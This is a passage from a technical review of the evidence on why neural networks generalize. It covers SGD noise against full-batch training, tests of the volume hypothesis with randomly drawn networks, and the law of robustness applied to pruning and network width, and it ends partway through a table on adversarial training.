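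Further runs suggest that the benefit of SGD comes more from taking steps on small parts of the data than from choosing those parts at random. Adding random noise to the full-batch gradient left most of the original gap open. One kind of noise lowered accuracy from 75.42% to 61.41%, and another raised it to 79.25%. SGD still reached 95.25% when it used the same batches in the same order in every epoch. The small loss from fixing the order nearly vanished when the team replaced batch normalization with a method that doesn't depend on the batch.

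The random crops and flips were another source of noise. To remove them, the team made ten altered copies of each image in advance and trained on this fixed dataset. Full-batch training with clipping and the penalty reached 95.11%, against 95.20% for SGD. Without augmentation, full-batch training reached 89.17%, while SGD reached 84.32% with its original settings and 90.07% with its step size doubled. Full-batch training could therefore have appeared about five points better than SGD if the team had kept the original step size.

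The recipe also worked on other networks, giving slightly higher accuracy than SGD on ResNet50, ResNet152 and DenseNet121, and accuracy half a percentage point lower on VGG16. It is impractical for training because it needs ten times as many passes through the data, plus extra computation for the penalty. But it used only 3,000 updates, compared with 117,000 for SGD, so matching SGD's accuracy doesn't require as many updates either.

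### A full-batch run that did not fit the data

By contrast, Johannsen (2026) concludes in *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* that noise plays a critical role. Johannsen trained a convolutional network with 814,000 parameters on CIFAR-10 for 80 epochs, without weight decay or augmentation. Test accuracy was 85.52% with batches of 32, 83.27% with batches of 2,048 and 32.71% with full-batch gradient descent. Johannsen bases the conclusion on the full-batch result.

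However, the full-batch network classified only 36.7% of its own training images correctly. It trained on 5,000 images instead of 50,000, with a step size of 0.001. It made one update per epoch, for a total of 80 updates over 80 epochs, compared with about 125,000 for batches of 32. Because this run never fitted the data, it can't show which of the possible fitting solutions training would reach without noise. It resembles Geiping and colleagues' full-batch run before tuning, but with even less training.

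The comparison across batch sizes from 32 to 2,048 is more informative, because all of those networks fitted the training data perfectly. But every network trained for the same number of epochs, so those with larger batches had fewer updates, a problem Hoffer and colleagues had pointed out nine years earlier. The paper also describes the step sizes as proportional to batch size, but the listed values are proportional only from 128 to 1,024. In that range, η/B is constant and accuracy falls only from 84.7% to 84.2%. Most of the overall difference in accuracy comes from the smallest batches, where η/B is higher, and the largest, where it is lower. This is consistent with Smith and colleagues' finding that η/B matters more than batch size alone, though the experiment can't separate that effect from the number of updates.

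### Training on each example once

All of these experiments used each training example repeatedly. Large language models mostly train on so much text that they use each passage about once, and the case that noise helps is much weaker in that setting.

With a fixed training set, the batch gradients average out to the gradient of the training loss. Many different networks can make that loss tiny, so noise can affect which of them training finds. If every batch contains new examples, there is no fixed set to memorize, and the batch gradients average out to the gradient of the expected loss on new data. Training is meant to reduce that expected loss, so with less noise it follows the right gradient more closely.

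In a model with one weight, w, and an expected loss of w²/2, gradient noise raises the expected loss. Suppose each gradient has a random error with variance 1 and the step size is 0.1. The average weight over many runs follows the same path as noiseless gradient descent, but individual runs keep fluctuating around the minimum, with an average loss of about 0.026. A batch eight times as large cuts this to about 0.003. In *Beyond Implicit Bias*, Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023) prove a general version for quadratic losses, in which noise leaves the average path unchanged and can only raise the expected loss.

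Neural networks don't have quadratic losses, so noise could still lead training to a better minimum. To test this, Vyas and colleagues trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-5m (five million synthetic images in the style of CIFAR-10), a ConvNeXt (a newer convolutional network) on ImageNet, and GPT-2-small (a language model with 124 million parameters) on web text. For comparison, they repeated each task with many passes over a smaller dataset, such as 50,000 images or about 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words).

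With many passes over the training data, larger batches were ahead at first, but smaller batches eventually reached better test performance. Larger batches stayed ahead throughout when training made only a single pass. The ImageNet result is less direct because that run made ten passes, with random augmentation to imitate a supply of new images.

The team compared runs after equal numbers of updates. In a single pass, larger batches then get more data as well as less noise, so the comparison could hide a small benefit of noise. Their better evidence comes from changing the batch size during training. They trained GPT-2-small with batches of 64 for 2,880 updates and then switched to 512. The loss dropped sharply, then followed almost the same curve as a run that had used 512 from the start, but with a delay. If noise had led the network to a different kind of solution, the curves should have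 stayed different.

The predictions converged too. On CIFAR-5m, Vyas and colleagues switched a network from batches of 32 to 512 after 1,500 updates and compared its class probabilities with those of a network that had always used 512. At equal loss, the two networks differed about as much as two networks that had always used 512 but started from different random weights. On these tasks, then, noise mostly slowed training. Their "golden path" hypothesis is that SGD follows the path of noiseless gradient descent with some fluctuation. They note that it fails in some toy problems and, in general, with many passes over the same data.

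The team found that weight decay could still improve performance in a single pass, so the result can't be explained by regularization being useless there. Given this result, sampling noise is unlikely to explain what language models learn in pretraining, though GPT-2-small is tiny by current standards. Repeating a limited supply of text recreates the conditions in which small batches helped.

### When noise matters, and for what

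On this evidence, small batches help most when training makes many passes over a limited dataset and nothing else provides the same regularization. The benefit depends on how well the researcher has tuned the full-batch alternative. In Geiping and colleagues' main experiment, the benefit shrank from 20 points to about two once full-batch training could fit the data properly, and to nothing measurable with the penalty and larger steps.

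The networks in the pruning study by Liebenwein and colleagues meet the first condition, since each CIFAR-10 run makes many passes over the same 50,000 images. The single-pass results therefore don't rule out the SGD explanation. But that explanation also requires that noise improves robustness, and the main experiments in these five studies measure only performance on ordinary held-out data. None compares small and large batches on corrupted images, adversarial examples or spurious features.

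Some of the papers address robustness indirectly. Keskar and colleagues suggest that the sharp minima left after data augmentation make a network sensitive to images outside both the training and test sets, but they infer this only from the sharpness. Johannsen added random noise to the weights, not to the input images, and found that the loss rose by 158% for a small-batch network and by 1,932% for a large-batch one.

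A more direct theoretical link comes from a 2022 analysis of a simplified model by Mignacco and Urbani, cited by Corlouer and colleagues, which associates noisier training with wider decision boundaries and hence more robust solutions. Geiping and colleagues' networks would be good for testing this because the SGD and full-batch versions are equally accurate on clean images, so any difference on corrupted images would be hard to attribute to overall accuracy.

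## Do randomly drawn networks that fit the data generalize as well as trained ones?

Full-batch training removes the sampling noise from SGD but still follows the gradient. To test whether the gradient matters, one can instead draw weights at random until a network fits the training data. If such networks do as well on new data as trained ones, SGD need not favor good solutions for trained networks to generalize, and the second premise of the pruning argument fails.

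### The volume hypothesis

In *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, Huang, Emam and colleagues (2020) trained a VGG13 network with 11 gradient-based methods and two gradient-free ones. The results differed somewhat, but every method generalized far better than a linear model. They concluded that implicit regularization comes largely from the shape of the loss function rather than the choice of optimizer.

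Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) developed this idea into the volume hypothesis in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*. The hypothesis holds that, among parameter settings that fit the data, those that generalize well fill most of the volume. SGD would then find good solutions simply because most solutions are good. Bad solutions would be rare, but they do exist. The team produced some by deliberately training small networks to fit 11 examples while getting five test examples wrong.

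An architecture can make some functions much more common than others before any training. For example, a model might multiply its input by three weights in a row, each either 0 or 1. Seven of the eight possible settings include a 0, so they give the constant function 0, and the eighth passes the input through. With ten weights, 1,023 of the 1,024 settings give the constant function.

### Guess and check

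Chiang and colleagues tested the hypothesis with a procedure they call guess and check, which redraws all the weights at random until the network classifies every training example correctly. The resulting networks are a random sample of all networks that fit the training data, so their average test accuracy shows how well a typical one generalizes.

Drawing random networks until one fits the data is extremely slow. If a random network had an even chance of getting each image right, fitting 16 images from two classes would take about 65,000 draws, and fitting 32 would take more than four billion. Chiang and colleagues therefore used LeNet, a small convolutional network, on two classes at a time from MNIST or CIFAR-10, and drew each weight uniformly between −1 and 1. They report that the random networks reached test accuracies comparable to those of networks trained with SGD on these very small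 training sets.

Peleg and Hein repeated the comparison with 16 MNIST images of the digits 0 and 7, collecting 2,000 fitting networks for each method. With weights starting between −1 and 1, SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy on test images and the random networks 82.8%, reproducing the original finding. But when they started SGD from the smaller weights that practitioners normally use, its accuracy rose to 96.3%.

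The size of the weights does not affect guess and check, because rescaling the layers of a ReLU network without bias terms leaves the predicted classes unchanged. But it strongly affects SGD. Making every weight in a five-layer network of this kind five times larger multiplies the outputs by 3,125. Once the network classifies the training data correctly, outputs that large bring the loss and its gradient almost to zero, so SGD practically stops as soon as it fits the data. Chiang and colleagues had in effect compared random networks with SGD runs that ended too early.

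Peleg and Hein also started SGD from random networks that already classified all the training images correctly. In almost every case, further training raised the test accuracy, and the final networks were no better or worse than those from ordinary SGD. This is hard to reconcile with the volume hypothesis, at least on such small datasets, because SGD moved from typical fits to ones that generalize better and that random sampling rarely finds. The likely reason, from the theory of separable classification, is that training on the logistic loss keeps increasing the margin after the training error has reached zero.

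Much of the generalization still comes from the architecture. Guessing would score about 50% with two classes, so the random networks were about 33 points above chance, and properly initialized SGD added about 13 more.

### Width helps SGD but not random networks

Earlier experiments showed that wider networks generalize better, but didn't establish whether width improves networks that fit the data in general or only those that SGD finds. Comparing trained networks with randomly drawn ones that fit the data can distinguish these possibilities, because if width improved the typical fit, the random networks would also generalize better as they got wider.

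Peleg and Hein narrowed LeNet to as few as a sixth of its filters, and ran similar experiments on a multilayer perceptron and a small ResNet. Even the narrowest LeNet could fit any labels on the training sets, which had at most 32 images, so all of these networks were overparameterized. For each training set, they used each method to collect 100 networks that fit the data, and repeated this with four different sets of images.

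Networks trained with SGD generalized better as width increased, on every architecture and on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The random networks stayed about the same, apart from a slight gain for the narrower LeNets on CIFAR-10. The chance that a random draw would fit the data also stayed the same. Margins, measured in LeNet, grew strongly with width for SGD but only slightly for the random networks.

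This is the most direct support for the third premise of the pruning argument, that the benefit of SGD's preference grows with the number of parameters. Widening the network didn't change how well a typical fit generalized, but the fits SGD found generalized better and better. The narrowest network also generalized well when the team trained it on 400 images instead of a few dozen. Good parameter settings therefore exist in the narrow network too, but SGD doesn't find them when it has little data. This resembles the reasoning about capacity in the pruning study.

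Chiang and colleagues reported that random networks improve with width. They compared networks at equal loss, after dividing each network's output by the product of the sizes of its weight matrices. Peleg and Hein objected that this divisor is not comparable across widths. When they instead divided by an estimate of how sensitive the output is to the input, random networks at equal loss got worse with width. Since the answer depends on the choice of divisor, they based their main conclusion on plain test accuracy.

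Adding layers always made random networks do worse, and made SGD do worse or left it unchanged. Deeper networks also fitted the training data less often when drawn at random, and had smaller margins. Peleg and Hein attribute the harm to the architecture, because it affected both methods. They don't claim that depth is harmful in general, and suspect that it would help random networks too with enough data. Parameter count is therefore too crude a measure for the pruning argument, since SGD's advantage grew with width but not with depth.

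All of these are two-class problems with at most 32 training images, except the run with 400. SGD used batches of two images, and the team ran no full-batch comparison, so the experiment can't separate the effect of gradient descent from that of minibatch noise.

### Counting networks on larger training sets

Drawing random networks until one fits the data is infeasible on bigger problems. With ten classes and 600 images, a network that guessed every label at random would get them all right once in 10⁶⁰⁰ attempts. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, instead estimated how many networks there are at each level of accuracy, a quantity physicists call the density of states.

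They restricted every weight to +1 or −1, so a network with N weights has exactly 2ᴺ possible settings. Write A for training accuracy, Q for test accuracy, and g(A, Q) for the number of settings with that pair of accuracies. The Wang–Landau algorithm estimates g by a random walk through the settings, beginning with the same estimate for every pair:

1. Flip a few randomly chosen weights (usually three to nine) and measure the new accuracies, A′ and Q′.
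2. Accept the change with probability min(1, g(A, Q) / g(A′, Q′)), using the current estimates of g.
3. Multiply the estimate for the walk's current pair by a factor f, which starts at about 2.718.
4. Once the walk has visited all pairs about equally often, replace f with its square root. Continue until f is almost exactly 1.

An ordinary random walk would hardly ever leave the most common accuracies. This one accepts a move from a pair of accuracies with an estimated 1,000 settings to a pair with a million only once in 1,000 times. It therefore spends as long at rare accuracies as at common ones, and the correction this requires gives the estimate of g. The longest run took 645 hours. Pakman and colleagues then found the most common test accuracy among settings with perfect training accuracy. The counts fall so steeply on both sides of this peak that a randomly drawn network that fits the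 training data would almost certainly have a test accuracy close to it.

The base network has one convolutional layer, a hidden layer of 64 units and about 76,000 weights. The wider network has 128 hidden units and about 152,000 weights. The table compares the typical random fit with networks trained on the full batch or on mini-batches. Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothing in ten classes.

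| Dataset and training images | Base, random | Base, full batch | Base, mini-batch | Wider, random | Wider, full batch | Wider, mini-batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% | 30.9% | 59.5% | 58.0% |
| MNIST, 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% | 68.7% | 84.1% | 83.6% |
| MNIST, 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% | 77.1% | 89.0% | 87.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 56.3% | 33.4% | 61.2% | 59.0% |
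| Fashion-MNIST, 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 69.4% | 62.0% | 77.5% | 76.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 75.7% | 68.1% | 79.6% | 79.8% |

Gradient-trained networks generalized better than randomly drawn ones in every case, but the gap generally shrank as the training set grew. For the base network on MNIST, the advantage of full-batch training fell from 30.2 points with 30 images to 13.5 points with 600. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the bias of gradient training is essential when data are scarce, and that the architecture matters more as the data increase.

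That conclusion depends partly on measuring the lead in percentage points. On MNIST, the random base network made about 1.7 times as many errors as the full-batch one with 30 images and about 2.2 times as many with 600, so by this measure the advantage of gradient training grew. On Fashion-MNIST the ratio fell from about 1.7 to 1.4. The shrinking gaps are therefore weaker evidence than they seem that random networks would eventually catch up, and 600 images is still a very small training set.

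The networks are also unusual because each weight can only be +1 or −1. The team trained them by keeping continuous weights and rounding them to these values when the network made predictions. Both the full-batch and mini-batch runs used Adam, which can reach different solutions than plain gradient descent. The results therefore compare random sampling with one kind of gradient training, rather than with the SGD used in the pruning study.

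### Why more data helps random networks

Each new training example rules out some bad fits. A function that gets 20% of all images wrong has a chance of 0.8¹⁶, or about 3%, of classifying 16 random images correctly. A function that gets 1% wrong has a chance of about 85%. The better function is therefore only about 30 times as likely to fit all 16 images, which won't outweigh the bad functions if they take up a thousand times as much volume to begin with. With 600 images, the factor is about 10⁵⁵.

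Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, studied the same effect in trained networks. They trained some networks on small parts of MNIST and CIFAR-10 and others on much more of the data. The networks with more training data also fitted the small datasets, so they were among the solutions that training on a small dataset could have found. To measure the volume around each solution, the researchers moved its parameters in 500 random directions and recorded the distance at which the loss on the small dataset passed a threshold.

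The solutions from small datasets had much larger volumes and generalized much worse. Better solutions existed, but they occupied so little volume that training never reached them. This fits Pakman and colleagues' finding that a typical network that fits the data generalizes poorly when data are scarce. It also goes against the idea that flat minima generalize best, since the flatter solutions here generalized worse.

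Fan and colleagues found exceptions in two artificial tasks, where the solutions that training reached had smaller volumes than those from larger datasets. They point out that this need not contradict the volume hypothesis, because many small regions can together take up more space than a few large ones. Their method measures one region at a time, so it can't show which kind of solution has the greater total volume.

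### Evidence that typical fits can beat SGD

*High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found more support for the volume hypothesis. The team studied networks with up to a million parameters, using a relative of the Wang–Landau algorithm that works with continuous weights. At low training loss, the most common kinds of network generally did better on new data than networks trained with SGD. The team calls this a high-entropy advantage because entropy in physics is the logarithm of the number, or volume, of possible states.

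Pakman and colleagues argue that Yang and colleagues' results differ from Peleg and Hein's because Yang and colleagues used much larger training sets. That is plausible, but the two studies also used different tasks and networks, and in Pakman and colleagues' own experiments random networks never generalize better than trained ones.

In the version Yang and colleagues published in 2026, the typical fit's advantage over SGD was larger in narrower networks, and Pakman and colleagues note that in one of the examples it disappeared once the network was wide enough. So SGD catches up with the typical fit as networks get wider. Peleg and Hein found a shift in the same direction, although the two teams disagree about which method is ahead. The trend doesn't prove that SGD's preference grows stronger with width, since the typical fit might get worse, or both might approach the best possible accuracy.

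An earlier and much smaller experiment conflicts with Peleg and Hein's result on depth. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022) used a small fully connected network to separate points on a spiral, and found that typical fits had very high test accuracy, which increased with depth. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* studies grokking, in which a network fits its training data long before it generalizes. It finds an even larger advantage for typical fits over gradient-trained networks, because gradient-based training can get stuck in solutions that generalize badly.

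### When random fits provably generalize

Theorists have proved that random fits generalize in teacher–student settings, where one network (the teacher) supplies the labels and another (the student) must reproduce them. Buzaglo and colleagues (2024) studied students whose weights can take only a limited set of values. *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry* (Yoshida, Ishikawa and Imaizumi, 2025) summarizes their result as showing that the number of training examples a random fit needs to generalize does not depend explicitly on the student's number of parameters.

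Pakman and colleagues describe the reasoning behind this kind of theorem. If a random draw has probability p of computing the teacher's function, guess and check will stop after about 1/p draws on average, or sooner if another function fits first. This is like choosing from a list of about 1/p functions. The number of examples needed to choose well from a list grows only with the logarithm of its length, so a p of one in a million requires roughly twice as many examples as a p of one in a thousand. Extra parameters don't hurt generalization unless they make the teacher's function much rarer. The argument therefore works best when the teacher is narrow and so computes a simple function.

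Yoshida and colleagues prove something stronger for continuous weights. With enough examples, a random exact fit has no test error at all. Let d be the number of parameters in the student, and let d₀ be the dimension of the set of settings that reproduce the teacher perfectly. With probability 1, the number of examples needed is at most

d − d₀ + 1

Each example adds an equation that the parameters must satisfy, which normally removes one dimension from the set of parameter settings that fit the data. Settings that agree with the teacher on every input satisfy all the equations automatically, so adding examples never shrinks the set of right fits. After enough examples, the set of wrong fits has fewer dimensions than the set of right ones, and a random draw has no chance of landing in it, just as a dart has no chance of hitting a line of zero width.

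In a deep linear network, this limit is the number of parameters in the teacher plus one, however large the student is. In a nonlinear network, the limit rises slowly with the student's width. For example, a teacher with 100 inputs, ten hidden units and one output has 1,021 parameters. A student of the same size needs at most 1,022 examples, and a student with 1,000 hidden units and 102,001 parameters needs at most 2,012.

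The strict assumptions require labels without errors, a student that can copy the teacher exactly, and functions that are smooth in a sense that excludes ReLU networks. Photographs with human labels are not guaranteed to meet any of these conditions. Yoshida and colleagues tested their limit with LeNet on MNIST, but they used Adam to find the fits because guess and check would have taken too long. They report that a gradient-free search gave largely consistent results. None of this shows that random fits are better than trained ones, or even as good before the limit is reached.

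### When random fits provably fail

In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, however, Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025) proved that guess and check generalizes worse in matrix factorization as the factors get wider, and becomes inferior to gradient descent. It generalizes better with more depth.

The two-by-two matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, ?) shows why width can make random fits generalize worse. If the model is a column of two numbers times a row of two numbers, every matrix it can produce has rank 1 at most. Any fit to the three known entries must then put 4 in the gap, whether it was trained or drawn at random. If the model instead adds up a thousand such products with random signs and sizes, each entry of the sum behaves almost like a separate random number, by the central limit theorem. The three known entries then give almost no information about the fourth,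 so random fits fill the gap with values scattered around zero.

Narrow factors limit the rank of their product, which helps every fit. Extra width removes that limit, and only gradient descent makes up for it, because from a small start it still tends towards low rank. Extra depth brings even random draws close to low rank, because a product of many random matrices tends to have one singular value much larger than the rest.

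This result agrees with Peleg and Hein that gradient training has a larger advantage in wider models. In their networks, however, SGD improved with width while the random fits stayed about the same, whereas in matrix factorization the random fits get worse. The two studies' results suggest opposite effects of depth.

### Simplicity in the architecture

If randomly drawn networks that fit the data generalize at all, the cause must be how the architecture maps parameters to functions. Pakman and colleagues report that, in the random networks studied by Mingard and colleagues (2025), the probability of drawing a function fell roughly exponentially with its complexity. When Mingard and colleagues changed the networks to behave more chaotically, this bias toward simple functions weakened and generalization got worse. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because they changed the bias and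 observed the effect on generalization.

Pakman and colleagues argue that this simplicity explains generalization, and that the volume hypothesis follows from it. Whether a fit generalizes depends on the task, so saying that fits that generalize take up most of the volume doesn't explain why they do. A preference for simple functions exists before anyone chooses a task, and it produces fits that generalize when the function to be learned is simple.

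In an earlier paper, Mingard and colleagues (2021) went further and argued that SGD chooses among functions with nearly the same probabilities as random sampling. Peleg and Hein reply that the approximation behind this claim needs infinitely wide networks. Their experiments also contradict the claim for small datasets, where SGD consistently found better functions than random sampling did.

In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) say this strong version is probably false for real networks. They defend a weaker one, in which SGD reaches each low-loss region with a probability roughly proportional to its size, without sampling evenly within it. They estimated the size of the region around a trained network in which the outputs stay nearly the same. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, a random draw had about a one in 10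 to the power of 360 million chance of landing in that region. Overfitted networks had smaller regions than networks that generalized well. This supports a link between volume and generalization, but it doesn't compare gradient descent with random sampling, so it can't rule out an additional bias in SGD.

### Gradients, noise and width

The architecture accounts for a large part of generalization in these experiments. In Pakman and colleagues' work, a typical randomly drawn network that fit 600 MNIST images classified 75% of new digits correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. On small datasets, networks trained by gradient descent generalized better than randomly drawn ones in experiments by Peleg and Hein and by Pakman and colleagues. Chiang and colleagues had found little difference between the two, but they used starting weights that made SGD perform worse. Yang and colleagues' results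 suggest that on larger datasets, trained networks may generalize no better than randomly drawn ones, or even worse.

There is no sign that gradient training's advantage over random sampling comes from mini-batch noise. Across Pakman and colleagues' two datasets, three training-set sizes and three architectures (the third was a slightly deeper network), full-batch training beat mini-batch training in 16 of 18 comparisons. Many of these differences are smaller than the variation between runs, and the team used one step size throughout, so this isn't a careful test of whether noise helps. The results do show that gradient training can beat random sampling without mini-batch noise. In matrix factorization, the preference for low rank also appears without this noise, in full-batch gradient descent.

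It is less certain that the benefit of gradient training grows with width. Peleg and Hein's experiments clearly support this, and the theorem for matrix factorization supports it in one simple model. But in Pakman and colleagues' experiments, the wider random networks also did better than the base ones in five of six comparisons, by up to 2.4 points. Doubling the width reduced full-batch training's lead over random sampling by 1.2 to 1.6 points at all three training set sizes on MNIST, but increased it by 0.7 to 2.4 points at all three sizes on Fashion-MNIST. Mini-batch training's lead grew in five of six cases, but the base network's mini-batch results varied by up to eight points between runs.

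The evidence therefore supports the third premise for width on very small two-class problems, but is mixed for problems with ten classes and a few hundred images. The pruning study used 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, far more than any of these comparisons between random and trained networks on real images. It also removed weights from networks that SGD had already trained, whereas Peleg and Hein trained each narrow network from the start.

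## Do more parameters make a network more robust?

Extra parameters could make a network more robust in two ways. They enlarge the set of functions the network can represent, so it may include smoother functions that still fit the data. They may also change which of those functions SGD finds. The pruning argument depends on the second effect, but the best-known theorem about size and robustness concerns only the first.

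### The law of robustness

The Lipschitz constant of a function f is the largest ratio between a change in its output and the distance its input moved to cause that change:

Lip(f) = max |f(x) − f(x′)| / ‖x − x′‖, over all pairs of different inputs x and x′

In the earlier regression example, the exact fits (1, 2) and (5, 0) have Lipschitz constants of about 2.24 and 5. When the constant is small, a small change to the input can't move the output far, whether the change is random or chosen by an attacker.

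Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that a model with few parameters can't both fit noisy data and have a small Lipschitz constant. Take n training examples with d input values each and a model with p parameters. If σ² is the variance of the label noise and the model's mean squared training error is lower than σ² by ε, then, up to constants and logarithms,

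Lip(f) ≥ (ε/σ) · √(nd/p)

With high probability over the choice of training data, this holds for every function that the model can represent. The theorem makes three main assumptions:

- The inputs are independent draws from an isoperimetric distribution, or from a mixture of not too many of them. In such a distribution, a function with a small Lipschitz constant has nearly the same value on almost all inputs. High-dimensional Gaussian data qualify, as do points spread evenly over a sphere. The scale is such that a typical input has a length of about 1.
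- The labels lie between −1 and 1 and are partly random, so that even the best prediction from the input has an error of σ².
- The weights are not astronomically large, and a small change in them changes the outputs by a limited amount.

The proof starts with a single function whose Lipschitz constant is L. Suppose the labels are coin flips between +1 and −1. The function is nearly constant on most inputs, so at least one of the two outputs must be rare, with a probability below about exp(−d/L²). Roughly half the examples have that label, so the chance that the function fits all n labels is at most about exp(−nd/L²), ignoring constants. A model with p parameters can represent about eᵖ noticeably different functions, ignoring logarithms. The chance that any of them fits is therefore at most exp(p − nd/L²), which is negligible unless L is at least about √(nd/p).

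Bubeck and Sellke also give a construction that nearly reaches the bound. It places a smooth bump at every training input, with a height equal to the input's label. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are far apart, so the bumps can be gentle. Each bump needs d numbers for its position and one for its height, for a total of n(d + 1) parameters. With fewer parameters, the construction can record the positions in only p/n dimensions. This brings the points closer together, so the bumps must be steeper, and the Lipschitz constant rises to about √(nd/p).

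### A numerical example

MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels, so nd is about 47 million. If we ignore the constants and the noise terms, the lower bound for a network with 4.7 million parameters is √10, or about 3.2. Removing 90% of the parameters leaves 470,000 and raises the bound to √100, or 10.

The ratio between these two numbers is more informative than the numbers themselves. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) proves a version of the law with explicit constants. For Gaussian inputs, its lower bound is at most √(nd/p)/512, which is below 0.007 before pruning and below 0.02 afterwards. Peter didn't try to optimize the constants, but bounds this low don't rule out a very smooth fit for either network.

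The right value of d is also unclear, because images of digits vary in far fewer than 784 independent ways. Bubeck and Sellke consider effective dimensions between 15 and 150. With 15, the two bounds in the example fall to about 0.4 and 1.4. Across the whole range, they predict that a smooth fit needs between one and ten million parameters. They compare this prediction with an earlier experiment in which Madry and colleagues trained networks of different sizes on adversarial examples. Accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about three million. The same reasoning suggests that a robust ImageNet model needs 10 to 100 billion parameters, while robustly trained networks of the time had 100 million to one billion. Bubeck and Sellke call this discussion highly speculative.

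The factor d comes from assuming isoperimetry. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops that assumption, and according to Peter the bound then weakens to the order of √(n/p). In the example, this gives 0.11 before pruning and 0.36 after. Pruning still raises the bound by a factor of √10, but from a much lower starting value.

### Does a chosen mask count as extra parameters?

A pruned network has fewer weights than its parent, but the choice of which weights to keep can also carry information about the data. To account for this in their theorem, Bubeck and Sellke consider a network that keeps any s of its p weights, and replace the term p · log A in the full bound with s · log(pA), where A collects the other quantities, such as the maximum size of the weights. There are at most pˢ ways to choose which weights to keep, so the choice adds log p to this term for each remaining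 weight.

Removing 90% of the weights therefore raises the bound by a factor of slightly less than √10. In the general estimate for deep networks, log A is at least about log p times the number of layers. For 20 layers, the bound still rises by a factor of about 3.1.

*No Free Prune* (Kumar, Luo and Sellke, 2024) refines this count by defining the effective number of parameters as the number of remaining weights plus the mutual information between the mask and the training data, which measures how much information the mask contains about the data. A mask fixed before training contains little, so the pruned network is no better off than a small one. A mask that depends on trained weights can contain much more. The choice of which 470,000 of 4.7 million weights to keep can contain at most about 2.2 million bits. If we count each bit as one parameter, the effective number is about 2.7 million,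 and the bound in the MNIST example is 4.2 instead of 10. This counting favors the pruned network, since a single weight usually takes several bits to store.

Filter pruning involves far fewer choices than pruning individual weights. A layer with 64 filters and 36,864 weights has one decision per filter, so its mask contains at most 64 bits of information. By this count, a filter-pruned network is almost as limited as a small network trained from scratch. This fits the lower prune potentials that Liebenwein and colleagues found for filter pruning, although they could also be lower because removing a whole filter removes useful weights along with useless ones.

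### A reason for pruning to hurt without SGD

The law covers every function that a network of a given size can compute, no matter how the function was found. Pruning could therefore make networks less robust even if SGD had no preference among solutions. Starting from a robust larger network doesn't avoid the limit. For distillation, which trains a small network to imitate a large one, Bubeck and Sellke point out that the large network's size can improve the small network's bound only by a logarithmic factor.

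However, the law may not apply to the losses that Liebenwein and colleagues measured. The Lipschitz constant depends on a function's steepest point, whereas their tests measured only corruption robustness. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit noisy data with an exponentially small average squared gradient, even when the law requires it to be steep somewhere. A small network could therefore be vulnerable to an attacker but stable under random noise.

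A newer result by von Berg and colleagues (2026), cited by Peter, covers the average case instead of the worst case. For classifiers that fit all n training examples, the average distance from an input to the decision boundary is at most of the order of p/(n√d), where p is now the logarithm of the number of available classifiers and must be at least n. If this p shrinks in proportion to the number of weights, removing 90% of the weights makes the limit ten times smaller.

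The law also requires label noise. Without it, a small model might contain a smooth function that gets every label right, and no lower bound could hold. Bubeck and Sellke suggest treating the hard part of a task, such as the few percent of images that good models get wrong, as noise, but they haven't proved that this works. The bound also doesn't apply if training stops before the error falls below the noise level.

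### A large network need not be smooth

The law sets only a minimum for the Lipschitz constant, so adding parameters lowers that minimum but doesn't guarantee a robust network. A network whose bound is 0.3 may have an actual Lipschitz constant of 50. Peter describes a 2023 analysis by Bombari and colleagues in which models with a fixed random first layer stay non-robust at every size, by the analysis's measure of sensitivity. Another type of model does become robust once p reaches the order of nd. In both cases, the outcome depends on the solution that training finds. *Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) proves that, in one setting, gradient descent converges to less robust two-layer networks even though robust ones exist.

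Even a smooth fit may do badly on new data under attack. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) connects the law to robust generalization, which is whether a low loss on attacked training examples carries over to attacked test examples. Suppose the noise variance is 0.25, a function with a Lipschitz constant of 1 has a mean squared training error of 0.04, and an attacker can move each input by 0.1. The attack can raise the training error to at most (√0.04 + 0.1)², or 0.09. The expected test error can't be below 0.25, because nobody can predict the noise in new labels. The gap between the two errors is therefore at least 0.16, and this minimum is larger for a smoother function with the same training error.

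More and colleagues derive lower bounds on the Lipschitz constant from this gap. Their general bound grows only as the d-th root of n, where n is the number of training examples and d is the input dimension. For MNIST, with 60,000 images of 784 pixels each, that root is about 1.01. A second bound, for functions with low loss, depends on how far the attacker can move the input. Neither bound depends directly on the number of parameters, which enters only under further assumptions such as isoperimetry. The connection therefore doesn't establish that larger networks generalize better under attack.

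### Width and adversarial training

In *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020) measured how width affects networks trained on adversarial examples. They used a 34-layer WideResNet on CIFAR-10 and multiplied its width by 1, 5 or 10. Multiplying the width by ten gives most layers about 100 times as many weights. The training loss was the ordinary loss plus λ times a penalty for predictions that change under attack.

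The team separated two requirements for withstanding an attack. The network must classify the original image correctly, and the attack must not change the prediction. They call the share of images that meet the second requirement perturbation stability, which includes images that the network gives the same wrong label before and after the attack. Robust accuracy is the share of images that meet both requirements.

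| Width | Clean accuracy, λ = 6 | Stability, λ = 6 | Robust accuracy, λ = 6 | Best λ | Clean accuracy, best λ | Stability, best λ | Robust accuracy, best λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.26% | 69.33% | 47.81% | 9 | 73.78% | 71.92% | 48.01% |
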